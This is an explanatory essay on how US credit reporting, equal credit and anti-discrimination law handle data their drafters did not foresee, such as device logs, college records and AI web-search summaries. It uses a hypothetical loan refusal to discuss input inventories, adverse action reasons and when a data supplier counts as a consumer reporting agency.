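# When consumer protection law assumes which data a decision uses

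## What it means for a law to assume which data a decision uses

Three bodies of US federal law protect people when lenders, employers or landlords use data to make decisions about them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs companies that compile reports on individuals and supply them to these decision makers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, as amended in 1976, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Anti-discrimination law, which includes ECOA, forbids decisions based on grounds such as race or sex in credit, housing and employment. Congress laid the foundations of all three between 1964 and 1976, when a lender typically relied on an application form, a credit bureau's file and its own records. Lenders' software now uses much more data, and a protection can fail when a decision depends on data that the drafters did not consider.

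A hypothetical loan refusal shows where the trouble arises. A lender turns down applicant A for a personal loan. The lender's system reached that result from five inputs, an input being any piece of data that a decision system uses about the person it judges:

- (a) a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing and repayment;
- (b) twelve months of A's bank transactions, which an aggregator (a company that fetches account data from banks) retrieved with A's permission;
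- (c) the device A applied from and the hour of the application, both of which the lender's own website logged;
- (d) the college A attended;
- (e) a language model's summary of a web search on A.

Most of these inputs come from practice. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, a law review article on credit scoring, Hiller and Jones (2022) describe lenders that may treat an application sent late at night as riskier than one sent by day. They also describe a company that used scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, to predict credit risk. Lenders have a good reason to look beyond credit histories, because about 26 million Americans have none and another 19 million have too little for a score. But Hiller and Jones warn that such data can correlate strongly with race and national origin. Input (e) is newer than their article.

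Inputs (c), (d) and (e) are unenumerated data, meaning data not named or foreseen as a basis for the decision in a law, its sample forms or its usual practice. Bank transactions are a borderline case because lenders have long asked for bank references, but not for a year of somebody's purchases.

### The three bodies of law

The FCRA grew out of alarm at what critics called the "dossier industry". Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, told the Senate in 1969 that reporting agencies held files on millions of Americans, covering their income and bill payments but also their habits, character and morals. He accepted that such files would continue to exist, but worried that no public standard kept them confidential and that computers were making them easier to pass around. Wu, Mancini and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, recount the debate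 in comments to a federal regulator. Congress enacted the law on 26 October 1970, and its opening findings in the U.S. Code describe reporting agencies as having "assumed a vital role" in assembling information on consumers.

Most of the Fair Credit Reporting Act depends on two definitions. A consumer reporting agency is a body that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide consumer reports to others. A consumer report is information from such an agency about a person that is used, expected to be used or collected to judge their eligibility for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. Credit bureaus are the most familiar of these agencies, but the Federal Trade Commission's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* page also lists medical information companies and tenant screening services.

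The Act gives people the right to see an agency's file on them and to dispute errors in it. Agencies must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and may release reports only for purposes the Act permits. A lender or employer that takes adverse action because of a report must tell the person. Adverse action means refusing credit, a job, insurance or similar, or making its terms worse. The FTC shares enforcement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes most of the rules, and with the bank regulators. Individuals can also sue over wilful or negligent violations.

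ECOA originally banned credit discrimination only on the basis of sex and marital status, according to the amendment notes to *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. They also required lenders to explain refusals. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application, and a refused applicant has a right to a statement of the "specific reasons". The lender can send the statement automatically or tell the applicant how to request it within sixty days.

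Regulation B, which the CFPB took over from the Federal Reserve Board under a 2010 law, sets out the detailed rules. It requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the main factors behind it, accurately and specifically. Here too, both private parties and the government can enforce the law. An applicant can sue for actual damages and, under the 1976 text, up to $10,000 in punitive damages; in a class action, the cap on punitive damages is $500,000 or one percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Agencies that cannot obtain compliance can refer a lender to the Attorney General, who can also sue without a referral over a pattern of violations.

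Several statutes prohibit discrimination. ECOA covers credit of every kind, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers jobs. Each lists protected characteristics, which are traits that decisions may not be based on. The lists overlap, but the Fair Housing Act includes familial status and disability and ECOA does not. The Department of Housing and Urban Development takes housing complaints and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes job complaints, while the Justice Department can sue over patterns of discrimination in housing and lending. Victims can also sue, but they have to prove their claim. Apart from ECOA's duty to give reasons, none of these statutes entitles the person affected by a decision to an explanation or a copy of the data.

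A discrimination claim can take two forms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, also called the effects test, occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court set out the effects test for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Regulation B applied it to credit from 1977 until the CFPB removed it in April 2026, as the National Consumer Law Center reports.

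### Three input assumptions

An input assumption is a condition in a law that works as intended only if decisions use certain data or certain suppliers. Drafters rarely state one explicitly. It tends to be part of a definition or a form that made sense for the decisions being made at the time.

The FCRA's protections assume that the data come from an outside reporting agency. They work for A's credit bureau file because the lender's notice must name the bureau, and A then has sixty days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute any errors in it. A has no such rights over input (c), which is first-party data, meaning data the decision maker gathered in its own dealings with the person. The Act excludes from its definition of a consumer report any report that contains only the reporter's own transactions or experiences with the consumer, and a lender that keeps its log to itself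 makes no report at all. If A applied at nine in the evening in Honolulu and the server recorded two in the morning, New York time, the FCRA gives A no way to find that out or dispute it.

Congress knew that lenders kept their own records. A plausible reason it did not regulate them is that people already know what those records contain, since a customer who paid a shop late knows it. That reasoning is much weaker for a device log, which A never saw and may not know exists.

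Between these two cases the Act provides a weaker protection. When a lender relies on an outside source that is not a reporting agency, it must tell the applicant that they have a right to ask in writing for the nature of the information. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample refusal notices, puts this notice in a separate paragraph from the one about reporting agencies. The notice offers neither a copy of the information nor a procedure for disputing it. An applicant's protection can therefore depend more on how the lender got a fact than on the fact itself. If A typed the name of the college into the application form, there is no supplier for the FCRA to regulate, but if the lender bought the same name from a vendor of education records, the vendor may be a reporting agency with all the duties that follow.

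The FCRA covers more than credit data, and its text in the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018) appears to leave room for newer kinds of data. A consumer report can contain "any information" that bears on one of seven traits: creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. The hour at which somebody applies for loans arguably bears on mode of living, and a web search about a person is largely a search for their reputation. Wu and colleagues write that this part of the definition is "usually not in question". The litigation concerns what the data are for and who supplies them.

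The Act's category of investigative consumer reports covers something very like input (e). In these reports, information on a person's character or way of life comes from interviews with neighbors, friends or associates. Drafters who provided for such interviews would hardly have objected to information from a web search. The legal difference between A's web summary and the old interview is that the lender's own system may have produced the summary, with no agency in between.

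A case that Wu and colleagues discuss shows how little the type of data can matter. Lindsey Kidd lost a job opportunity after a background check on CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters research platform, falsely showed a conviction for theft. A conviction bears on character, and the employer used it for hiring, which the Act covers. But Kidd lost her case in 2019, when a federal appeals court held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency because it had no specific intent to furnish consumer reports. The company barred the use of CLEAR for such reports, made subscribers certify that they would not use it that way, and closed accounts that broke the rule. Wu and colleagues, who want broader coverage, think that courts have narrowed the Act beyond its words. But they disagree with the courts about suppliers and purposes as well as data types, and a longer list of data types in the definition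 would not have helped Kidd.

ECOA's reasons requirement rests on a different assumption, that reasons are familiar and short enough to state in a line. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. These rules are sensible if applicants can work out for themselves how a factor counted against them, as they can with traditional factors. Somebody who moved house two months ago, for example, knows what "length of residence" means for the application.

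The commentary requires a lender to disclose a principal reason even if its connection to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. By the same logic, if the hour of the application was a principal reason for refusing A, the lender has to name it. A notice reading "time of application" would be accurate, but A might not be able to tell whether the hour was too late or too early, or why either should matter. Input (e) is harder still, because "web search summary" identifies only a source. The reason lies somewhere in the text, perhaps in a sentence about the bankruptcy of another person with A's name. No one can state that reason in a line until someone has worked out which sentence lowered the score.

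Anti-discrimination law has relied on the assumption that discrimination can be traced to an identifiable input. An investigator asks whether race or sex was among the factors, or whether some factor was a proxy, an input or combination of inputs that stands in for a protected characteristic. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) simulates credit pricing on mortgage data and argues that this scrutiny of inputs has become a fallacy in algorithmic lending. Disparate impact has always been concerned with outcomes, but Gillis extends this concern to disparate treatment, which historically did not consider them.

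In A's case, none of the five inputs is labeled "race" or "sex". Yet if the college admits only women, input (d) nearly reveals A's sex, and the web summary might mention a church, a place of birth or a wedding. Nobody at the lender chose those details as factors. When many inputs each reveal a little about a protected characteristic, a model can combine them without any single input standing out as the source of the problem.

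Some scholars think the assumption can be repaired. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* derives from Title VII case law a statistical test for reviewing an algorithm's inputs, and presents it as legally viable and ready for use. The disagreement is about whether the inputs are few and stable enough for such a test. That is more plausible for a college name than for a paragraph of generated prose that differs for every applicant. The question also matters more in credit now that Regulation B no longer includes the effects test. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe disparate impact as the traditional foundation of fair lending law, but a claim under the regulation now depends on showing either disparate treatment or a proxy that the lender designed or applied with discriminatory intent.

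### Closed lists and illustrative lists

These laws contain many lists, some closed and some illustrative. A rule with a closed list covers only the items on it. An illustrative list gives examples of a category that the law defines separately, so the rule can also cover items that aren't listed.

ECOA's protected characteristics form a closed list. If A's lender refused every graduate of a certain college, that alone would not violate ECOA, because education is not on the list. A would have to connect the college to sex, race or another listed ground. The original 1974 act listed only two grounds, and race was not one of them, so a Black applicant refused because of race had no claim under it. Courts could not add race to the list, so Congress had to amend the act.

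Some closed lists name inputs instead of grounds, and these become outdated fastest. Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids a lender to consider whether a telephone listing exists in the applicant's name, but allows the lender to consider whether the home has a telephone. The likely purpose was to protect married women, since directories usually listed a couple's number under the husband's name. The rule is still in force, but it doesn't apply to what a lender infers from the phone A used to apply.

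A more useful provision of the same section has a similar limit. If a lender considers credit history, it must also consider, at the applicant's request, information suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness. Applicant A can use that rule to explain a missed payment in the bureau file, but not to explain the device, the hour or the college, because the drafters limited the right to credit history.

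The sample refusal notices are the clearest example of an illustrative list. The first form lists 23 reasons plus a line for "Other", and the CFPB calls the forms "illustrative". If the actual reason is missing, the lender has to add it or write it in, and checking the closest box does not satisfy the rule. The duty comes from the statute's words "specific reasons", which contain no list. A lender that refused A because of the hour and checked "limited credit experience" would therefore have broken the law, even though the form has no box for the hour.

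In practice, lenders can come to treat an illustrative list of reasons as fixed. Proper use of the sample forms guarantees compliance with the reasons requirement, so lenders have an incentive to stay close to the printed wording. This is harmless while the printed reasons match the factors in use, but becomes a problem when a lender adds a new input to its system without updating the notice template.

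A closed list can also be broad. The FCRA's list of seven traits is closed, yet it covers nearly anything one could record about a person. Regulation B is broader still, because it says a lender "may consider any information obtained", so long as the lender does not use the information to discriminate. There is no list of approved inputs, and none of the five inputs in A's case is unlawful merely because it is new.

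## Listing the data a decision system draws on

A lender cannot state its main reason for refusing A, and A cannot dispute a mistake, until somebody has worked out which data the system used. The first task is therefore to list the inputs. The lender has to do this because A sees only the application form and the refusal notice.

### Five questions about each input

The inventory should start from the data the system read when it made the decision, and trace each item back to its origin. Policy documents are a poor starting point because they describe what the company meant to use. For each input, the lender records the answers to five questions:

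1. Where did it come from?
2. Who assembled it? The answer can decide whether the FCRA applies.
3. Is it a fact or an inference? An inference is a statement about a person that a system produces, such as a score or a label, as distinct from a recorded fact.
4. Did the person supply it? People can usually check what they typed into a form, but not data they have never seen.
5. Can the lender reproduce it later? A lawsuit may come long after the refusal. By then the credit file will have changed and some web pages will have disappeared.

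If one input gets two different answers to a question, the lender should split it into two entries. A's case looks like this:

| Input | Source | Who assembled it | Fact or inference | Supplied by A? | Reproducible later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Credit bureau file | Lenders that report A's accounts | The bureau | Mostly facts; any score is an inference | No | Only if the lender keeps the copy it received |
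| (b) Bank transactions | A's bank | The aggregator | Dates and amounts are facts; categories are inferences | A gave permission but did not see what the lender received | Yes, if the lender keeps the download and the category labels |
| (c) Device and hour | A's browser and the lender's server | The lender | Facts, though "late at night" depends on the time zone | Yes, without knowing it | Yes, if the lender keeps the log |
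| (d) College | A's form, or a vendor of education records | The lender or the vendor | The name is a fact; a rating of the college is an inference | Yes, if A typed it | Yes for the name; a rating needs its date |
| (e) Web search summary | Pages that the search returned | The lender's system, with a search provider | Inference | No | Only if the lender saved the pages and the summary |

Input (b) shows why the third question matters. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, used bank data from an aggregator whose own models had sorted every transaction into one of 64 categories, such as salary, rent or loan payment. If A pays rent to an individual landlord through a payment app, such a model might label the payments as transfers. The lender's system would then treat A as having no rent to pay, even though every amount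 in the record was correct.

A person's rights can depend on who supplied the data, so a list of inputs by kind alone is incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024) names the main kinds of data that the three national credit bureaus have not traditionally used in scores: phone, rent and utility payments, checking account transactions, education and occupation, shopping and browsing habits, device use, and social media. Hiller and Jones separate financial data from what they call "fringe" data, such as the location an application came from. Both groupings are useful for spotting unenumerated data, but neither includes the supplier. A rent payment, for example, can reach a lender through an aggregator, through a data broker, or through a credit bureau if the tenant has signed up for a service that adds rent to the file.

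### From a scorecard to a web search

A traditional scorecard is the easiest system to list data for. It adds up points for a dozen or so named variables, such as income and years in a job, so most of the list is already on the scorecard.

Even a scorecard's list of variables may not show all the data behind a decision. Staff at Earnest Operations, a student loan company, chose the variables and weights for its refinancing scorecard. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The name doesn't show that the input was the applicant's college, or that the figure described other people's repayments. These details come from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement in which Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million while denying the state's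 allegations. The ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates it to 10 July 2025. According to the settlement, underwriters could also override the model in practice until 2018, and Earnest had no set way to record their reasons. A complete list of the model's variables would therefore have left out any other information the underwriters used.

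Machine learning developers can turn raw records from a few sources into thousands of features, which are numbers calculated as inputs to the model. Suppose A's lender sorts twelve months of transactions into 64 categories, then computes the number of payments, their total and the largest payment for each category in each month. That gives 64 × 12 × 3 = 2,304 features from input (b) alone. The list of features is the same for every applicant and each feature has a formula, so a lender that keeps its code can always produce the list.

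Reviewing a list of a system's inputs is harder than producing one. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand input variables, many of them not traditionally used in credit scoring. The lenders had no process to ensure that staff adequately reviewed variables for discrimination risk before adding them to a model. They kept any input that their analysis found contributed to accuracy, without considering how much. Reviewing variables one at a time would also miss combinations that act as proxies for protected traits.

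The list also goes out of date when the model changes. In 2017 and 2020 the CFPB gave the online lending company Upstart no-action letters, which offered some assurance against enforcement while Upstart used a particular model that considered borrowers' education and work history. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency ended the arrangement in June 2022 because Upstart wanted to add variables to the model. The list therefore needs a version number and dates.

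A decision system that uses a language model may have no fixed list of the data it draws on, though some still work much like older systems. *CADENCE* (2026), a system for forecasting a business's next payments, draws on about 47 million bank transactions from the underwriting records of the lender Slope. A language model first labels every transaction with the other party's name, a category and a subcategory. An inventory can list those labels like any other feature, provided it records them as inferences and names the model that made them.

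Other systems draw on a less fixed set of data. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* describes tools that write a credit memo, with a risk analysis and a recommendation, from the borrower's documents as well as outside news and market data. An agent, a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal, can also decide what to search for. A search on applicant A might return a wedding page and a stranger's bankruptcy notice, while a search on the next applicant might return only local half-marathon results. No one could have reviewed "bankruptcy of a namesake" in advance, because it was never a variable. The model may also rely on associations from its training, such as one about A's college, that appear on none of the pages it found.

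The lender can list in advance only which sources the system may search and what question it must answer. The lender has to compile the rest of the inventory separately for each applicant, while the system is running. Even a complete log would not show which sentence changed the result.

### What the extra data add

Lenders collect unlisted data because some of it predicts default. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Rise of FinTechs* by Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2020. It covers 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the furniture first and gave customers fourteen days to pay, so each order was in effect a small loan, averaging about €318. An order counted as a default when the shop passed the unpaid bill to a debt collector after three reminders.

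The shop had a credit bureau score for 254,808 of the orders. It also had ten variables that any website can record, which the researchers call the digital footprint:

- the type of device, its operating system, and whether the customer had blocked tracking;
- the route to the site, such as an advertisement or a price comparison page, and the time of day;
- the email provider, and whether the address contained the customer's name or a number;
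- whether the customer made a typing error in the email address or wrote only in lower case.

Default rates varied with several of these variables. The average default rate among customers with a score was 0.94%. It was 1.97% for orders placed between midnight and six in the morning, 1.79% for Android users against 1.07% for iOS users, and 5.09% for the roughly one in a hundred customers who mistyped their email address. Combining variables separated customers further. Mac users with an address from T-Online, a paid German provider, had a default rate of 0.36%, while Android users with a Yahoo address had a rate of 4.30%.

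Berg and colleagues measured the total effect using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%. The credit bureau score alone reached 68.3%, the ten footprint variables alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. Combining them helped because they were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of about 10%. The footprint also worked about as well for the 15,591 orders from customers who had too little credit history for a score.

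Two of the ten variables are A's input (c), so the study is good evidence that a lender might want them. It is weaker evidence about a US personal loan because the bills were small and short-term, 10 to 15% of the defaults were fraud, and the shop had already turned away customers with a predicted default rate above 10%. What a person's email provider or phone reveals about them has probably also changed since 2016. The researchers expected people to change their behavior if lenders used such data widely.

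Newer evidence on bank transactions suggests a smaller gain, at least for people who already have a credit history. Zhao and Cochran began with 750,266 US consumers who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They linked each person's bureau records to bank data from the aggregator and built models to predict serious default within twelve months. The approval figures below assume a lender that accepts applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 3%.

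| Model | AUC | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistical model, bureau data only | 86.53% | 65.18% |
| Same, with bank data added | +0.29 points | +0.5 points |
| Machine learning, bureau data only | +1.78 points | +2.5 points |
| Machine learning, with bank data added | +2.01 points | +3.0 points |

Most of the improvement came from the method rather than the new data. The gain isn't comparable to the furniture shop's 5.3 points, because the shop started from a single score and a much lower baseline. The sample also left out the people most likely to benefit, since everyone in it had a credit score and it leaned toward higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe bank data would have helped more with a broader sample, but say they cannot confirm it. They cite CFPB estimates that about 32 million Americans had no credit score in 2020, down from 45 million a decade earlier.

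Small businesses resemble that group more closely because many are too young to have much history. Howell and Matsumoto (2025) analyzed more than 38,000 small business loans from two online lenders in *Sharpening the Focus*. FinRegLab (2025), which published the study, reports that cash-flow data improved predictions particularly for early-stage companies and owners short of money.

### How many lenders use such systems

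*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, across 151 jurisdictions. Of the firms that answered, 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. For agents, 52% were at least piloting them and 23% had moved beyond a pilot, but these two figures cover all uses, not just lending. The survey's figures are global, and they overstate how many lenders use unenumerated data because "AI" includes models that use only bureau data.

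Mastercard, which sells data services to lenders, has surveyed them about the data they use. In its *Expanding access to credit through smarter insights*, 76% of lenders say their use of alternative data has grown over the past five years, and 87% plan to add more within two years. In its *State of Credit Decisioning*, 89% of lenders still use at least one traditional kind of data for consumer loans, and 56% buy from more than five outside data providers.

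Figures for employers are less complete. In the Cambridge survey, 151 financial firms were at least piloting AI in human resources, a category wider than hiring, compared with 183 for credit risk. Listing the data a system uses is a problem in hiring too. Job applicants suing Eightfold, which sells hiring software, allege that it gathers data on candidates from well outside their applications.

### How an inventory goes wrong

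**Renamed features.** A vendor may combine A's device and the hour of the application into a single number and sell it as an "engagement index". The lender's inventory then contains an entry that nobody can interpret. Every purchased feature should come with a definition, the raw data behind it and a version number, and the lender has to secure these in the contract before it needs them. Names can also stop matching within one company. According to the allegations in the Earnest settlement, the menu from which staff picked reasons for refusal omitted some of the education variables that the models used, so staff chose some other reason. Giving each input a permanent identifier, and linking every reason on the menu to one, would have exposed the missing variables.

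A purchased score takes up one line in an inventory but may draw on hundreds of inputs. In the furniture shop study, Berg and colleagues note that the German bureau's score "may use" gender, age and past addresses, which they describe as information that US law keeps out of bureau scores. They had the score for a quarter of a million orders and still could not be sure whether it used them. A lender that buys a score needs the seller's list of inputs for each version, and notice when the list changes. If the seller refuses, the lender can enter the inputs as "unknown", which at least alerts whoever later tests the system for discrimination.

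If A's lender saved only the summary of its searches, it cannot find out whether the bankruptcy mentioned there was A's. Running the search again doesn't help, because the results and the model may have changed. The lender would need to save the search terms, the time of the search, the text of each page as the system read it, the model version and its instructions, and the summary.

Developers already do something similar with structured data. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a design for scoring small businesses in Malaysia from their bank statements, keeps the calculated features in a database so that auditors can trace them. The Earnest settlement goes further by requiring the company to store each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how that prediction was used. Earnest must also inventory its models at least once a year, listing their algorithms, training data, parameters, dates of use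 and fair lending test results. The inventory does not have to record who assembled an input or whether the input is an inference, so Earnest could comply fully and still lack the facts that determine whether the FCRA applies.

When the lender saves web pages, it also stores text about people who never applied for anything, including the bankrupt stranger who shares A's name. It therefore needs a date for deleting the copies as well as a rule for keeping them. The Earnest settlement sets a four-year retention period for records of Earnest's algorithmic decisions.

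## Deciding whether a data supplier falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The inventory shows who assembled each piece of data about A. A has the FCRA's rights to see the data and dispute errors only if the supplier is a consumer reporting agency. Two definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* determine which suppliers qualify.

### The elements of the two definitions

A consumer report is a communication of information about a person, in any form, that meets four conditions:

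- It comes from a consumer reporting agency.
- It bears on at least one of the seven traits, which run from creditworthiness to mode of living.
- Somebody uses it, or expects its use, or collected it, at least partly as a factor in judging whether the person is eligible for something.
- That something is credit or insurance for personal, family or household use, a job, or another purpose the Act permits, such as a license, a government benefit or a transaction that the consumer started.

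A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that:

- works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative;
- regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers;
- does so for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties.

An agency must also use some means of interstate commerce, which any company with a website does.

The seven traits exclude almost nothing. The payment condition excludes news sites and others that publish for free. "Regularly" excludes a company that passes on information once, and a court can also use the word to weigh covered uses against all others. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit Sets Standard for Defining a Consumer Reporting Agency* (2019), the trial judge in Lindsey Kidd's case did so. The judge found that there were too few improper background checks, compared with more than 100,000 searches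 a day, to show that Thomson Reuters "regularly" assembled information as an agency does.

Information can be a consumer report because of how it is used, how it is expected to be used, or why it was collected. Of these, the reason for collection goes back furthest in time. If a credit bureau collected a consumer's income for lenders and then sells the figure to an advertiser, the figure is still a consumer report, and the Act generally forbids the sale. A data broker that collected the same figure only for advertisers can argue that the Act never applied.

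### A partly circular definition

The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" in terms of each other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, and an agency is a company whose purpose is to furnish consumer reports. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the words "Circular as it is" when restating the definition of an agency in a footnote to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022). FTC staff wrote in 2011 that the terms are "mutually dependent and must be construed together."

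The Act's definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" are only partly circular, because each also has conditions that don't depend on the other. A court can take the definition of an agency and replace "consumer reports" with the conditions a report has to meet. An agency is then a company that, for pay, regularly assembles information on people in order to supply it to third parties. The information must bear on at least one of the seven traits the Act lists, and somebody must use it, expect to use it or have collected it for an eligibility decision.

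That version is workable, but it doesn't settle how far the company's purpose must extend. Suppose a vendor sells college records to marketing firms, and one buyer uses A's record to refuse a loan. The vendor certainly meant to supply the record. Most of the litigation is about whether the vendor also had to intend the record to be used for loan decisions.

### The intent test in Kidd

In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp* (2019), the Second Circuit held that a supplier falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act only if it intends its information to serve as a consumer report. In November 2014, Kidd was the top candidate for a job on an immunization program at Georgia's public health department, but lost it because Thomson Reuters's CLEAR platform produced a false report that Kidd could not correct in time.

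Kidd argued that a company becomes a consumer reporting agency if it intends to sell reports that turn out to meet the definition of a consumer report. The court disagreed because the Act says "for the purpose of," a phrase the Supreme Court has linked to specific intent, meaning a conscious aim to bring about a result. It cited two other appeals courts as reading the Act the same way. In a case about stolen computers that held patient data, the Seventh Circuit had held that a hospital group was not an agency because it collected the data to get paid by insurers. The Ninth Circuit had required intent in *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a case about mortgage software.

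The court then noted that Thomson Reuters marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks, and screened each applicant for an account. Every two years, subscribers had to renew their promise not to use it for covered purposes, and they had to confirm their purpose before every search. Of 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016, 46 drew a complaint of covered use, about one in three million. The company found no misuse in 12 of them, had the users in 24 renew their promise, and closed the accounts in the other 10. The court decided that, on that record, no reasonable juror could find that Thomson Reuters intended to furnish consumer reports.

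### Why an intent test rewards a disclaimer

Suppose vendors X and Y sell the same college records. X tells lenders that they can use its records for loan decisions, and so takes on the Act's duties of accuracy, disclosure and dispute handling. Y writes "not for credit decisions" into its contracts and does not ask what buyers do. If coverage depends on what the vendor intended, Y avoids those duties and their costs, and an applicant harmed by an error in Y's records has no rights under the Act. The CFPB made this argument in a rule it proposed in December 2024, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, writing that a test based on the seller's own belief "would incentivize willful ignorance".

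Kidd raised the same objection, and the Second Circuit replied that a disclaimer alone is not enough. Courts look at everything the company did. If a supplier knew that customers made substantial use of its data for covered decisions and did too little to stop or monitor it, a jury could infer intent. By that reasoning, Y would risk liability as soon as it learned that lenders regularly bought its data.

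The FTC's 2012 settlement with Spokeo supports the court's point. Spokeo, a people-search company, built profiles from online and offline sources, including social networks. The FTC alleged that Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters and human resources departments for screening applicants. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use the site for purposes the Act covers. The FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make sure its existing customers complied. Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000. The settlement didn't decide any point of law, but it shows that the agency considered a disclaimer worthless if the company's own marketing contradicted it.

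Defenders of the intent test can also point out that a supplier does not control its customers. If actual use alone decided the question, a supplier with strict rules would become a consumer reporting agency whenever enough customers broke them. FTC staff took a middle position in 2011, writing that a report should not count as a consumer report if the supplier took reasonable steps to prevent covered uses and neither knew of such a use nor could reasonably anticipate it. Unlike the Second Circuit's test, this one can cover a careless supplier that never intended a covered use.

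The reply works well against Y but less well against a vendor that has good paperwork and little idea of what its customers do. The 46 complaints about CLEAR were only the reported cases, as the Second Circuit noted. Applicants seldom find out which database an employer consulted. Robert McBride, a plaintiff in *Henderson*, saw the report an employer had used on him only after he sued the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

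The Act protects consumer reporting agencies from most claims of defamation, invasion of privacy and negligence, unless they acted with malice or willful intent to injure. The National Consumer Law Center's *Data Gatherers Evading the FCRA May Find Themselves Still in Hot Water* calls this part of a bargain that Congress struck in 1970, in which agencies accepted duties of disclosure in return for limits on lawsuits. A company that wins by showing it is not an agency gives up that protection, so Kidd might have sued Thomson Reuters for libel under state law. But a libel suit comes after the job is lost, and it doesn't give people a right to check their files beforehand.

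### First-party data and LinkedIn

The Act limits the exclusion for first-party data to information "solely" about the reporter's own dealings with the consumer. A store that tells a lender how A paid the store's bills is outside the Act, but the exclusion no longer applies if the store adds what another store told it. Companies under common ownership can share more. A's lender can pass its own records on A to a sister company, and can also pass on other information, such as details from the application, if it clearly tells A beforehand and gives A the chance to refuse. Medical information has stricter rules.

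The exclusion becomes harder to apply when people type their histories into a company's website. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), a federal trial court in California considered a feature that LinkedIn sold to subscribers. An employer entered an applicant's name, and LinkedIn listed people in the employer's network who had worked at the same company as the applicant at the same time. Tracee Sweet alleged that an employer withdrew her job offer after contacting references it had found this way.

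The court dismissed the complaint on several grounds. It applied the first-party exclusion because LinkedIn got the job histories from its own dealings with its users. It also found that LinkedIn was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had gathered the histories to help users share them. The lists did not bear on Sweet's character, since they only named people who might know about it, and employers used them to find references, not to judge eligibility.

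The ruling on references is easier to accept than the one on first-party data, because a list of former colleagues is not itself an opinion on the applicant. A job history that a user typed in, however, describes dealings with employers that LinkedIn did not witness. Read broadly, the decision would let any website sell the college and career details that users entered in their profiles without becoming a consumer reporting agency. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

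### The suppliers in A's case

The definitions and cases give the following results for A's five inputs:

| Input | Supplier | Position under the Act | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Credit file | Credit bureau | Clearly in | Sells files to lenders for credit decisions |
| (b) Bank transactions | A's bank | Clearly out | Reports only its own dealings with A |
| (b) Bank transactions | Aggregator | Disputed | Whether it assembles or evaluates |
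| (c) Device and hour | The lender | Clearly out | First-party data, no third party |
| (d) College, typed by A | A | Clearly out | No supplier |
| (d) College, bought | Vendor of education records | Disputed | What the vendor intends or should expect |
| (e) Web pages | General search engine | Almost certainly out | No purpose of furnishing reports |
| (e) Web pages | People-search site | Disputed | Its marketing, and how it enforces its terms |

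If a vendor sells education records to lenders for underwriting, it meets every condition, even if its contract denies this. This is less certain if the vendor sells mainly to marketers and A's lender bought the records through an intermediary. Under *Kidd*, A would then need evidence that the vendor knew where its records went.

### The bank-data aggregator

The legal treatment of input (b) depends on who reports it. A's bank can report A's transactions without becoming a consumer reporting agency, because they are the bank's own experience with A. This first-party exclusion does not cover the aggregator's report to the lender, because the aggregator has no such account relationship with A and is passing on the bank's records.

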